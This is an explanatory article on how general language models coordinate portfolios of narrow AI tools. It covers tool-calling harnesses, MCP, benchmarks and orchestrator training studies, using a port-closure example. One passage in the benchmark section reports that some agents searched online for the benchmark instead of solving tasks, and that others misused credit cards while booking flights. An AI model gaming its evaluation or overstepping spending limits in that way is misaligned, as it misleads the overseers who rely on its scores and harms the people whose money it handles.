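# General language models as coordinators of narrow AI tools

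## What is a tool portfolio, and what would its general component be?

A tool portfolio is a set of narrow AI tools that one user or organisation has and uses together for larger goals. A narrow tool is a program or model built for one kind of task, such as forecasting weather or detecting vehicles in images. In recent years developers have often put a large language model in charge of such a set. The language model reads a request in ordinary words, decides which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs, passes data between them and turns the results into an answer. A model that makes these decisions at run time, while the system is handling the request, is called an orchestrator. Many such systems are called toolkits or suites of specialised tools, which raises the question of how much of their ability comes from the tools and how much from the language model.

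The main alternative is a fixed workflow, a sequence of tool calls that a programmer codes in advance, with no model choosing the steps. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, draws a similar distinction between workflows, which follow predefined code paths, and agents, in which the language model directs its own steps and tool use. But the guide's workflows include a pattern in which a central model breaks the task down as it goes and delegates the pieces, so the label alone doesn't establish whether a model chooses the steps at run time.

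### A port before a storm

Suppose a port has to decide whether to close before a storm, and owns three tools. The weather model takes a place and a time window and returns forecasts of wind and waves. The ship tracker takes an area of sea and returns the position, speed and destination of every vessel in it. The scheduling optimiser takes a list of arrival times, the free berths and a deadline, and returns the berthing order that wastes the least time. Even if all three are excellent, none of them can take the question "should we close tomorrow?" as input.

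Someone first has to specify the question for the tools: which hours, which stretch of water, and what wind speed makes it unsafe to put a pilot aboard. Say the forecast has gusts passing that limit at 14:00. The tracker lists eleven ships bound for the port, but it gives positions and speeds and the optimiser needs arrival times, so someone calculates those and finds that four ships could arrive in time. The optimiser finds room for three. Someone still has to decide what to do, because the fourth ship might be able to ride out the storm at anchor, or it might be carrying medical supplies. The forecast might also be uncertain enough that closing at noon is wiser. And if the tracker's feed froze two hours ago, the schedule is worthless, but the optimiser's output wouldn't show that.

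A duty officer can do this joining work, an orchestrator can do it at run time, or a programmer can do it in advance by writing a fixed workflow. A fixed workflow works well as long as the question is the same for every storm. It still relies on the programmer's judgement, and somebody has to change the code when the port adds a berth or needs to account for tides.

*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a real design of this kind for a mine's operations centre. Its orchestrator takes a dispatcher's question, splits it into sub-tasks, calls subordinate agents that handle matters such as equipment performance, and writes an answer that cites the calls it is based on. The orchestrator "carries no domain analytics of its own" and chooses which agent to call by reading each agent's free-text description and schema, a formal list of the inputs it accepts.

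The general component is usually a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks through further training or prompting. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) traces the term to the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and points out that an agent is a system in which the model is one part. An agent pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its actions based on the results. People dispute whether a whole portfolio with an orchestrator counts as an agent. Different firms may supply the agent and the model, so the port could buy its storm adviser from a logistics company and never deal with the developer of the language model inside it.

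### Three senses of "general"

Much of the disagreement about these systems comes from the word "general", which people use to mean breadth, the ability to handle unfamiliar situations, or independence.

Official reports usually use "general" to mean broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, applies "general-purpose AI" to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in a narrow domain, such as chess, and excludes self-driving cars from its scope as narrow systems. By this definition, the port can make its portfolio more general just by buying more tools.

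Using an unfamiliar tool from its description is a separate ability. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) defines a tool description as the function's name, documentation of its behaviour and, optionally, its parameters. Suppose the port buys a tide gauge with such a description. A capable orchestrator can call the gauge the same afternoon, without waiting for a programmer to rewrite the code as the fixed workflow would require. The model must understand the documentation because, as the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) points out, it has no memorised pattern of calls to use instead.

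The most useful concept here is developer-aware generalisation, which François Chollet defines in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. Including the developer matters because a system can look flexible when its programmer foresaw the cases and wrote them in. The general component of a portfolio, then, is whichever part lets it handle tasks and tools that nobody prepared it for. That part could be a language model or, at a port with an experienced duty officer, the officer.

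Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this ability fairly directly in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*. They renamed 200 commands from Google's cloud toolkit so that a language model could not have seen them in training, then set 50 questions that each needed at least two commands. Models given only the documentation did significantly better than models given only worked examples. In one case, a model without the documentation wrote "-P" for a setting that is written "--port" in the new tool, apparently carrying it over from the Linux command scp. The 200 descriptions did not fit in the prompt, so a plain keyword search did part of the tool selection by choosing which ones the model saw. However, the main model was GPT-3.5, which is far behind current ones, so I'd treat the result as a floor for what current models can do.

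Independence, or autonomy, is the freedom to pursue goals unaided. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score autonomy and generality on separate scales from 0 to 5, and a more autonomous system can be less general. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, attributes autonomy to how people configure a system, whereas tools determine which actions an agent can take and the underlying model largely determines how complex a goal it can pursue. At the port, a single permission setting might determine whether the same orchestrator, with the same tools, recommends closure to the harbour master or issues the closure notice itself.

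A general model can therefore have a very limited role. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a deployed assistant whose orchestrator is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3, an open-weight language model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The developers restrict the orchestrator to structured tool calls, closing actions and fallback conditions. A second model writes the reply to the customer and cannot call the retrieval tools or choose a new action.

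### Drexler's services and the generalist as specialist

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is an early and full statement of the idea that general ability could come from coordinated specialists. K. Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of services that would each perform some task, such as developing new services or coordinating existing ones. He offered this as an alternative to picturing advanced AI as a single agent with something like a mind. His model was the division of labour in a company. Running a chemical plant, for example, draws on organic chemistry and finance, but the knowledge it takes overlaps only a little with the chemist's or the accountant's.

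Drexler also suggested that tasks might be matched to services by representing both as points in a high-dimensional space, with similar ones close together, so that finding a service for a task becomes a search for near neighbours. Where a task falls in a gap between existing services, a service-developing service builds a new one. Engineers could hard-wire the matches during development or let the system make them at run time. He held that an integrated, extensible collection of services would itself be general artificial intelligence. His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), say that the "C" (comprehensive) in CAIS fills the role of the "G" (general) in AGI.

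That claim is about the whole collection and leaves open whether any single part has to be general. A near-neighbour search is also a much simpler coordinator than a language model that plans. Drexler wrote before GPT-2 and later admitted that he had no idea how strong and general language models could become. His 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* gives the coordinator a much larger role. Large models become orchestrators that specialise in comprehension, holding context and high-level reasoning, while smaller models supply depth in particular domains. The orchestrator is therefore an identifiable general component.

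The economic case rests on a short calculation. Training cost grows with the number of parameters times the amount of training data. The best amount of data grows in proportion to the parameters, so cost grows with the square of model size. A model of 50 billion parameters is a tenth the size of one with 500 billion and costs a hundredth as much to train:

(500 ÷ 50)² = 100

The budget for training one 500-billion-parameter model is therefore enough to train 100 models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 100 models have 5 trillion parameters in total, ten times as many as the single large model, and each is cheaper to run.

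The sum is correct, but it leaves out the data requirement and the coordinator. Each smaller model trains on a tenth as much data as the large one, so a hundred of them need ten times as much in total. Unless that much data can be found, the specialists must share much of it, in which case what they learn overlaps and the tenfold gain in capacity shrinks. Half the compute budget would train a coordinator of about 354 billion parameters (500 divided by the square root of 2), and the other half would still train 50 specialists of 50 billion each.

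Specialised models need less computing, but Drexler says developers kept building bigger general models because specialisation requires other work. Someone has to identify where specialisation makes sense, curate the training data, evaluate the outputs and recognise a model's limits. The people with the expertise to do this are in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, and few of them know machine learning. AI companies have concentrated on abilities they can evaluate themselves, notably software. They could get capital more easily than time, knowledge and human coordination. Using specialised models together also requires choosing the right one, keeping context as work passes between them and managing the sequence.

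Drexler thinks both kinds of cost are now falling, because AI assistants can guide a cardiologist through building a cardiology model and AI systems can do the coordinating. It is plausible that general models make narrow ones practical in this way, but the essay's evidence is weaker. Its concrete cases include Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model coordinates 150 biomedical tools, but its figures on industry adoption come from a language model's summary that Drexler did not verify and asks readers not to cite as fact.

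### Testing for a general component

Someone who calls a "collection of narrow tools" a general system in disguise is making three claims. The first is that the portfolio contains a general component. The second is that without this component, the portfolio could not do the work, or could not do it well enough to compete. The third is that descriptions of the system hide the component.

A system can include a language model without needing one, as may be true of a port that asks the same question before every storm. The general component is easy to see in the mining design, but generality can also be hidden in the tools. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools and distinguished narrow-purpose ones, such as a tool that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general-purpose ones that control a web browser or run arbitrary code. A portfolio that includes browser control is hardly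 a set of narrow tools, whatever coordinates them.

Two kinds of experiment can help show whether a general component is present and whether it is necessary. One is a swap test, which replaces one component and keeps the rest fixed. For example, researchers could give the port a weaker language model with the same three tools and measure how much worse its decisions get. They could then restore the original language model, substitute a worse weather model, and compare the two declines. The test can mislead if engineers tuned the prompts and tool descriptions to the original language model, because the replacement then starts at a disadvantage that has little to do with general ability.

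A removal test takes out a component and measures what the system can still do. Hsieh and colleagues ran a small one on tool documentation. In one task, a language model used 20 vision modules to judge whether a statement about a pair of images was true. Without worked examples, it scored 63.40 with documentation and 0.00 without it. On a set of science questions, removing the documentation only lowered the score from 79.91 to 78.25. Even the zero should be interpreted cautiously, because the model also had no examples, and scores without documentation depended heavily on how many examples the prompt contained.

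Removing an orchestrator requires the same care. If nothing replaces it, the system stops, which shows only that a part is missing. In a fair test, the port's engineers would have time to write the best fixed workflow they can, or to train a specialist model for the whole task. On the image-pair task, a model fine-tuned on the same dataset scored 76.30, well ahead of the language model with its 20 tools.

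## How does a language model coordinate specialised tools?

A language model can read and write text, but it can't run a weather model or query a ship tracker, so an ordinary program, which developers call a harness, connects it to the tools. The harness places the user's request and the tool descriptions in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. The model reasons about the request and writes either an answer or a call, which is short structured text that names a tool and gives values for its parameters. The harness runs any tool the model calls and adds the result to the context, and the model rereads the whole context before writing its next step. The loop stops when the model writes an answer without a call, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending.

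AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use*, a guide for developers on Amazon's cloud, gives the example of a tool that finds the most popular song on a radio station. The model requests the lookup, the developer's program runs it, and the model writes the reply. Because the developer controls that program, they can make it refuse certain calls or hold them until a person approves.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as three equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

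```
a(t)   = π( h(t) )
o(t)   = E( a(t) )
h(t+1) = h(t) + [ a(t), o(t) ]
```

At each step, the language model chooses an action based on the history so far. The environment, which includes the tools, returns an observation, and the harness adds both to the history. In this basic loop, the tools never exchange data directly. For example, a ship tracker's findings reach a berth scheduler only if the model copies the relevant part into a call to the scheduler.

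### The port's question, call by call

Suppose the port's engineers give the scheduling optimiser this description:

```
name:         schedule_berths
description:  Returns the berthing order that wastes the least time,
              and lists any ship that cannot berth by the deadline.
parameters:   arrivals     list of ships with arrival times
              free_berths  list of berth names
              deadline     text
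```

On 7 December the harbour master asks whether to close the next day, and adds that pilots can't board in gusts above 35 knots. With similar descriptions for the other two tools, the orchestrator might proceed like this:

| Step | What the model writes | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_forecast(place="pilot station", window="8 Dec 06:00-20:00")` | Hourly wind and waves, with gusts passing 35 knots at 14:00 |
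| 2 | `list_ships(area="within 300 nautical miles")` | Positions, speeds and destinations, with eleven ships bound for the port |
| 3 | Arrival times for the eleven ships, then `schedule_berths(arrivals=[4 ships], free_berths=[...], deadline="14:00")` | Error: deadline needs a date and a UTC offset |
| 4 | `schedule_berths(arrivals=[4 ships], free_berths=[...], deadline="2026-12-08T14:00+01:00")` | A berthing order for three ships, with one left over |
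| 5 | An answer: close at 14:00, berth three ships in this order, and find out what the fourth is carrying | Nothing, because the loop has ended |

The call at step 3 failed because the tool description lists the deadline as text without giving a format. The error message supplied the format, and the model used it even though nobody had written a rule for that error. A programmer writing a fixed workflow would probably have hit the same error once in testing and fixed it permanently, but the model may repeat the mistake in later runs unless someone improves the description.

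Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* explains that a tool's schema can require a date without showing how to write it, or include an optional field without showing when to fill it in. In the company's internal tests, adding a few sample calls to the tool descriptions raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%.

### From three tools to hundreds

Developers arrived at this design over a few years. In 2022 AI21 Labs described MRKL, a system in which a language model routed parts of a question to expert modules such as a calculator. Toolformer, published by Meta researchers in early 2023, was a language model trained to insert calls to a handful of tools into its own text. The closest precursor to today's orchestrated portfolios was HuggingGPT, from spring 2023, in which ChatGPT split a request into tasks, chose a specialised model for each based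 on its description on the Hugging Face site, and summarised the results. In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its programming interface, so developers could get calls in a structured format instead of extracting commands from free text.

Each connection between an application and a tool still needed its own code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, gives these connections a shared format. A tool's owner sets up an MCP server, a program that lists the tools with their descriptions and typed parameters and accepts calls in the standard form. Connecting ten applications to 20 tools would otherwise take 200 custom connections, but with MCP each application and each tool's owner implements the protocol once, which makes 30 implementations. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* reports that the community has built thousands of servers and that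 the industry treats MCP as the de facto standard. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Code execution with MCP*, says he no longer uses MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries do the same job more effectively.

The protocol makes it easy to connect more tools than a model can use well. Anthropic gives the example of five servers with 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) before the user has asked anything. The total depends heavily on the length of the descriptions, and Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* gives a figure of only 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools. Models also choose less accurately from a long list. *Smart Tool Selection* (Tzolov, 2025) reports that accuracy falls when a model has 30 or more tools with similar names.

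Tool search addresses both problems by keeping most descriptions out of the context. The model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few others that it uses often. When it needs another tool, it writes a query, and the harness matches the query against tool names and descriptions and adds the few that fit to the context. In Anthropic's example, this cuts the starting context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Tzolov measured token savings of 34 to 64% in Spring AI, another developer's framework. On Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and that of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic doesn't describe the test tasks, but the smaller gain for Opus 4.5 suggests that stronger models are less affected by having many tool descriptions in context.

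The matching can be as simple as a keyword search, and it resembles the near-neighbour search that Drexler imagined for matching tasks to services. But here a language model decides when to search, words the query and chooses among the results. The search also depends on how well the tool descriptions are written. Anthropic gives a bad example, a tool named "query_db_orders" with the description "Execute order query", which gives a search little to match.

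Tool results also take up space in the model's context. If the model copies a transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from one application to another, the text passes through it twice, which can add 50,000 tokens, and the model may miscopy something. To avoid this, the model can write a short program that calls the tools and passes data between them, which the harness runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. In Anthropic's example, the model has to find which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget. If it calls the tools one at a time, more than 2,000 expense items enter its context and it has to add them up itself. If it writes a program, it sees only the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent.

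This method reduced Anthropic's average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of knowledge retrieval rose from 25.6% to 28.5%, a much smaller change. Anthropic also reports a reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but only for a single worked example. The generated program resembles a fixed workflow, except that the orchestrator writes it at run time for one request.

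An orchestrator can also hand a whole subtask to a subagent, another language model with its own context and often its own tools. The orchestrator uses the subagent much like any other tool, writing instructions and getting back a report. The subagent might read 50 web pages without any of that text taking up space in the orchestrator's context.

Recent models score higher with subagents. R&D World (2026) compiled developers' results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents, which cut its failures by almost half. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 84.3% to 88.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% without subagents and 91.9% with them (R&D World, *Agentic coding benchmark*, 2026).

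### How reliable tool use is now

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is a test that resembles a real tool portfolio fairly closely. Its 1,000 tasks draw on 220 tools from 36 working MCP servers, with real rate limits and error messages. The requests never name a tool. For each task the model gets 15 tools on average, of which it needs about four, and the rest are plausible distractors. The experts' solutions took 9.8 calls on average. A language model checks the final answer against a list of factual claims, so the model being tested can use any sequence of calls that produces the right facts.

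Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has the best published score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, at 88.1%. Claude Fable 5.1 has 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 has 85.8%, with margins of error of about two points. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gets 69.8% under the same scoring, so progress has been quick. Claude Opus 5.5 is not listed yet. However, an answer passes if it earns 75% of the available credit, so the port's orchestrator could get the closing time wrong and still pass if three other claims were right.

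Bandi and colleagues also had an automated judge diagnose about 6,900 failures by 20 models. It attributed 36.7% to errors in the tool calls, such as choosing the wrong tool or entering malformed parameters. The other 63.3% were failures of understanding or judgement, such as stopping too early or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct results. OpenAI's o3 Pro, a strong model for mathematics, passed only 44.5% of tasks, and in 40.1% of its failures it had not called a tool.

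The causes of failure change between model generations. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped too early in 36.3% of its failures, compared with 3.8% for Opus 4.7, but faulty synthesis of the results accounted for 25.0% of Opus 4.7's failures. For strong models, then, writing a valid tool call is now the easier part of coordination, and more of the remaining errors come from deciding what the results mean and whether they are sufficient.

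*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), or Toolathlon, tests models on longer tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools. The best score at publication in October 2025 was 38.6%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) simulates customer service in which the customer must also act, for example by changing a setting on a phone. The tested models did significantly worse when they had to guide a user than when they controlled all the tools themselves. An orchestrator at a port has the same difficulty whenever it needs a ship's captain to do something.

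Benchmark scores can understate a model's ability. A blog post by dave.engineer, *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), quotes Anthropic's account of an airline task in which the benchmark expected the model to refuse to change a basic economy booking. Opus 4.5 found that it could legitimately upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) examined agents' logs and found that some agents searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others misused credit cards while booking flights.

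Success rates are much lower on work that is closer to a whole job. HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, requires agents to follow company policy while using internal tools and MCP servers. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 52.3%. The same model also has the top score, 21.25%, on the Remote Labor Index, Scale Labs' test of real freelance-style projects. Both tests require much more than tool coordination, so coordination alone can't explain the low scores. Still, the results suggest that scoring 88% on MCP-Atlas doesn't give an orchestrator an 88% chance of completing a real project.

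### How errors compound

Longer tasks give an orchestrator more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the task, then the chance of completing n steps is p multiplied by itself n times. For 20 steps at 98% each:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So an orchestrator that gets 98% of its steps right would complete only about two-thirds of 20-step tasks. To complete 90% of them, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

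Error recovery breaks the assumptions behind this sum. At the port, the failed call didn't ruin the task, because the error message was in the context when the model wrote its next call. The success of step 4 therefore depended on what happened at step 3. If the model notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the rate of fatal errors per step falls from (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − r). With a 2% error rate and 80% of errors repaired, 0.4% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises to about 92%:

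0.996²⁰ ≈ 0.92

A language model can correct a tool's error only if the error leaves some sign. If a port's ship tracker freezes but still returns normal-looking positions, the final answer can be wrong even when every later step handles its input correctly. If the tracker also returns timestamps, the model could catch the fault by comparing them with the current time, but it may not make that check.

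Shared causes also make errors cluster. A model that misreads the request may go wrong at nearly every step of one run, while another run has no errors. For the same average accuracy per step, clustering leaves more runs without errors than the 67% figure suggests.

MCP-Atlas gives a rough estimate for current models. Under the simple formula, a pass rate of 88.1% on tasks averaging 9.8 calls corresponds to about 98.7% per call. This overstates how often a single call is right, because some tasks passed after the model repaired an error or despite a partly wrong answer. Models also fail to repair some errors, which was the main cause of 10.3% of the failures that Bandi and colleagues diagnosed.

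### When a central coordinator helps or hurts

One argument for dividing a task among several agents under a central orchestrator is that a second agent could check the first one's work. To test whether dividing tasks improves results, Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, including one in which an orchestrator assigns work to subagents and combines their findings. The experiment covered 260 configurations across six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All arrangements had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial.

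The single agent in this study already orchestrates tools, so the comparison shows what happens when a coordinator of other agents is added. The study has no condition in which narrow tools work without a language model.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Central orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of an entry-level analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
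| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | about 32% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The financial tasks divide well because one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third assesses operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. When the orchestrator divided up this task, one agent researched a recipe that a single lookup would have returned, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did necessary work. The token budget was fixed,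 so the messages between agents used tokens that a single agent would have used on the task. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

At the port, checking the forecast and locating the ships could happen in parallel, but the berth schedule depends on both results. With three tools and a few calls, a team of agents probably wouldn't be worth using.

The study's evidence for the checking argument is weaker than its headline numbers suggest. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold under a central orchestrator. They derived these factors from the text of the agents' logs to measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. Failed tasks increased only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold. In their regression, neither error amplification nor its interaction with the number of tools had a statistically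 significant effect on performance.

Kim and colleagues also propose that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to hurt performance. They call this threshold their most robust result, but it comes from the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which they report only as a directional pattern. The term that passes their strictest test is the single agent's score by itself, which mainly shows that models that do well alone also do well in teams. The regression still picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, so the practical advice may be more reliable than any one coefficient.

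More recent models have gained from subagents well above that threshold, as the BrowseComp and Terminal-Bench scores show. This is most likely because Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed, whereas a developer trying for the best score can spend more on every subagent. Extra agents still bring diminishing returns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building web applications, found that each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight agents. Beyond that, tokens per agent rose and total use kept rising.

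Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three companies' models, centralised teams did better with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator than with the reverse. This result is encouraging for developers who train small models to orchestrate, but the subagents were general language models that could interpret a vague instruction and choose how to search. A weather model or a berth scheduler can't compensate for a poor instruction in that way.

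## Where in an orchestrated system does the general ability sit?

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, teams did better with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents than with the reverse, so the most general part of a system need not be the part in charge. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) provide better data in *ToolOrchestra*. They trained Orchestrator-8B, a language model with only 8 billion parameters, to run a set of tools that included GPT-5, a much stronger model. Orchestrator-8B scored slightly higher than GPT-5 did when GPT-5 ran search and code tools itself, at less than a third of the cost.

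### Training an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator

Su and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour behind its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is a run of the tool-calling loop, with up to 50 turns. Its reward is:

```
R = P · M   if the attempt solves the task
R = 0       otherwise
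```

M lists how often an attempt called each tool, whether it succeeded, and its cost and duration, which are entered as negative numbers. Each number is rescaled to between 0 and 1 across a batch of attempts. P lists how much the user cares about each item in M, and the reward is the sum of each number in M multiplied by its matching number in P.

Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 1 and cost a weight of 0.5. One attempt solves the task for 10 cents, a second solves it for 30 cents, and a third fails after spending 5 cents. The rewards are 1.4, 1.0 and 0, because a wrong answer gets no reward however little it costs. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward, 0.8, from each reward and divides by the spread. It therefore reinforces the 10-cent success strongly and the 30-cent success weakly, and discourages the failure.

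The training tasks included about 4,000 synthetic ones in ten domains, such as railways and medicine, with databases and functions generated by a language model. Su and colleagues gave the model being trained a random subset of the tools for each task and varied the prices, so it had to rely on the tool descriptions and could not just memorise which tool usually works. For tools that were themselves language models, another model wrote the description after seeing how the tool handled ten tasks. It described Qwen3-32B, for example, as strong at mathematical reasoning but sometimes wrong about function parameters.

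### Two swap tests

Su and colleagues tested the result on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of very difficult questions from many academic disciplines. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. The third is τ²-Bench, the customer service simulation by Barres and Dong.

The "basic" tools are web search, a local document search, a code interpreter and functions for particular domains, such as one that looks up a flight's status. The "full" set adds models specialised in code or mathematics and four general language models, including GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

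| Orchestrator | Tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 cents |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents |
| Qwen3-8B | Full | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| GPT-5 | Full | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B | Full | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |

(Costs are averages over HLE and FRAMES.)

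Replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5 and keeping the basic tools raises the HLE score from 4.7 to 35.1. Keeping Qwen3-8B and adding the other models as tools raises it to 30.6, which is 85% of the same gain. Adding the models as tools achieves 89% of the replacement's gain on FRAMES and 85% on τ²-Bench.

Both swaps add GPT-5 to the system, one as the orchestrator and the other as a tool. With the full set of tools, the untrained Qwen3-8B made about 12 tool calls per problem, six of them to GPT-5, and the cost was nearly the same as with GPT-5 as the orchestrator. So the general ability can sit in the tools instead of the orchestrator, but when it is in neither, the HLE score stays at 4.7.

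The specialised models probably contributed little. Orchestrator-8B made 8.2 calls per problem, and only 0.3 of them went to the dedicated code and mathematics models. General models received 4.6, including some requests to write code, and search and the code interpreter received the other 3.3. This evidence is indirect, because there is no test of Qwen3-8B with the specialised models but without the general ones.

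### Why GPT-5 did worse with more tools

GPT-5 with the full tool set scored 21.2 on HLE, lower than the 23.4 it scored without tools. If the gains from the two swaps added up, it would have scored about 61.

The immediate cause is that GPT-5 handed most of the work to a weaker model. It made 5.6 calls per problem to GPT-5-mini and 2.7 to another instance of GPT-5. Su and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards related models. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 was trying to save money. Its costs were 41% lower with the full set than with the basic tools, and the instructions in a pilot study with a similar set-up asked for the best results at the lowest cost. If the main experiment included a similar instruction, GPT-5 may have followed it and misjudged how much accuracy it would lose. Either way, an orchestrator's general ability is of little use when it passes the problem to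 a weaker model and accepts the answer.

The other untrained orchestrators fit this account. Su and colleagues tested six models with the full set, and the more often a model called GPT-5, the higher it scored on all three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 called GPT-5 6.2 times per problem and scored 34.6 on HLE. Llama-3.3-70B called it 1.8 times, mostly called another copy of itself, and scored 19.7. Six models are a small sample, and they differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that much of an untrained orchestrator's score came from how often it called the strongest model.

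Orchestrator-8B, however, called GPT-5 only 1.6 times per problem, fewer than any of the others, and had the highest scores. Training raised its scores by 6.5 to 7.9 points over the untrained Qwen3-8B using the same tools, and cut the cost by two-thirds. So the small model learned when a problem needs the expensive model and when a cheaper one will do.

Orchestrator-8B's lead over GPT-5 with basic tools is less certain, because it is only 2.0 to 2.5 points and the results have no margins of error. OpenAI also reported 84.2 for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7. Orchestrator-8B would be four points behind OpenAI's figure.

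### An unfamiliar set of models

Su and colleagues also gave Orchestrator-8B a set of models that it had not seen in training, in which the strongest was probably Claude Opus 4.1. Its HLE score fell from 37.1 to 22.0. This looks like a failure to generalise, but the new models were also much weaker at these tasks than GPT-5:

| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 |
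| Orchestrator-8B with the original models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 |
| Orchestrator-8B with the unfamiliar models | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 |

With either set of models, Orchestrator-8B scored two to three points higher than the strongest available model did with basic tools, except on FRAMES with the unfamiliar models, where it scored ten points higher. Most of the drop on HLE therefore seems to come from losing GPT-5. With the unfamiliar models, Orchestrator-8B still did better than any untrained orchestrator, including GPT-5, which scored 16.4 on HLE.

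Two parts of this system provide its general ability. Orchestrator-8B can read the description of an unfamiliar model and decide when to use it, but solving a hard problem in physics or law still depends on GPT-5 or Claude.

### How small can an orchestrator be?

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller orchestrator, built from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and a "head", a single added layer with about 10,000 parameters. The head converts the small model's internal state into ten scores, and the system discards the text the small model writes. Seven of the scores determine which language model to call next, and three determine whether that model plans (thinker), solves (worker) or checks the answer (verifier). The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns.

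Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 parameters in total, using an evolutionary method. It tests random variations of the parameters on some tasks and averages the better ones to get the next starting point. This suits a system in which every attempt requires several paid calls to large models and the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. The evolutionary method reached 61.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 25.3% for a standard reinforcement learning method.

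TRINITY used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open-weight models. It averaged 70.4 on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming. When Xu and colleagues sent every call to GPT-5 but kept TRINITY's three roles, the average fell to 66.0. Without limits on answer length, TRINITY scored 86.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5 alone.

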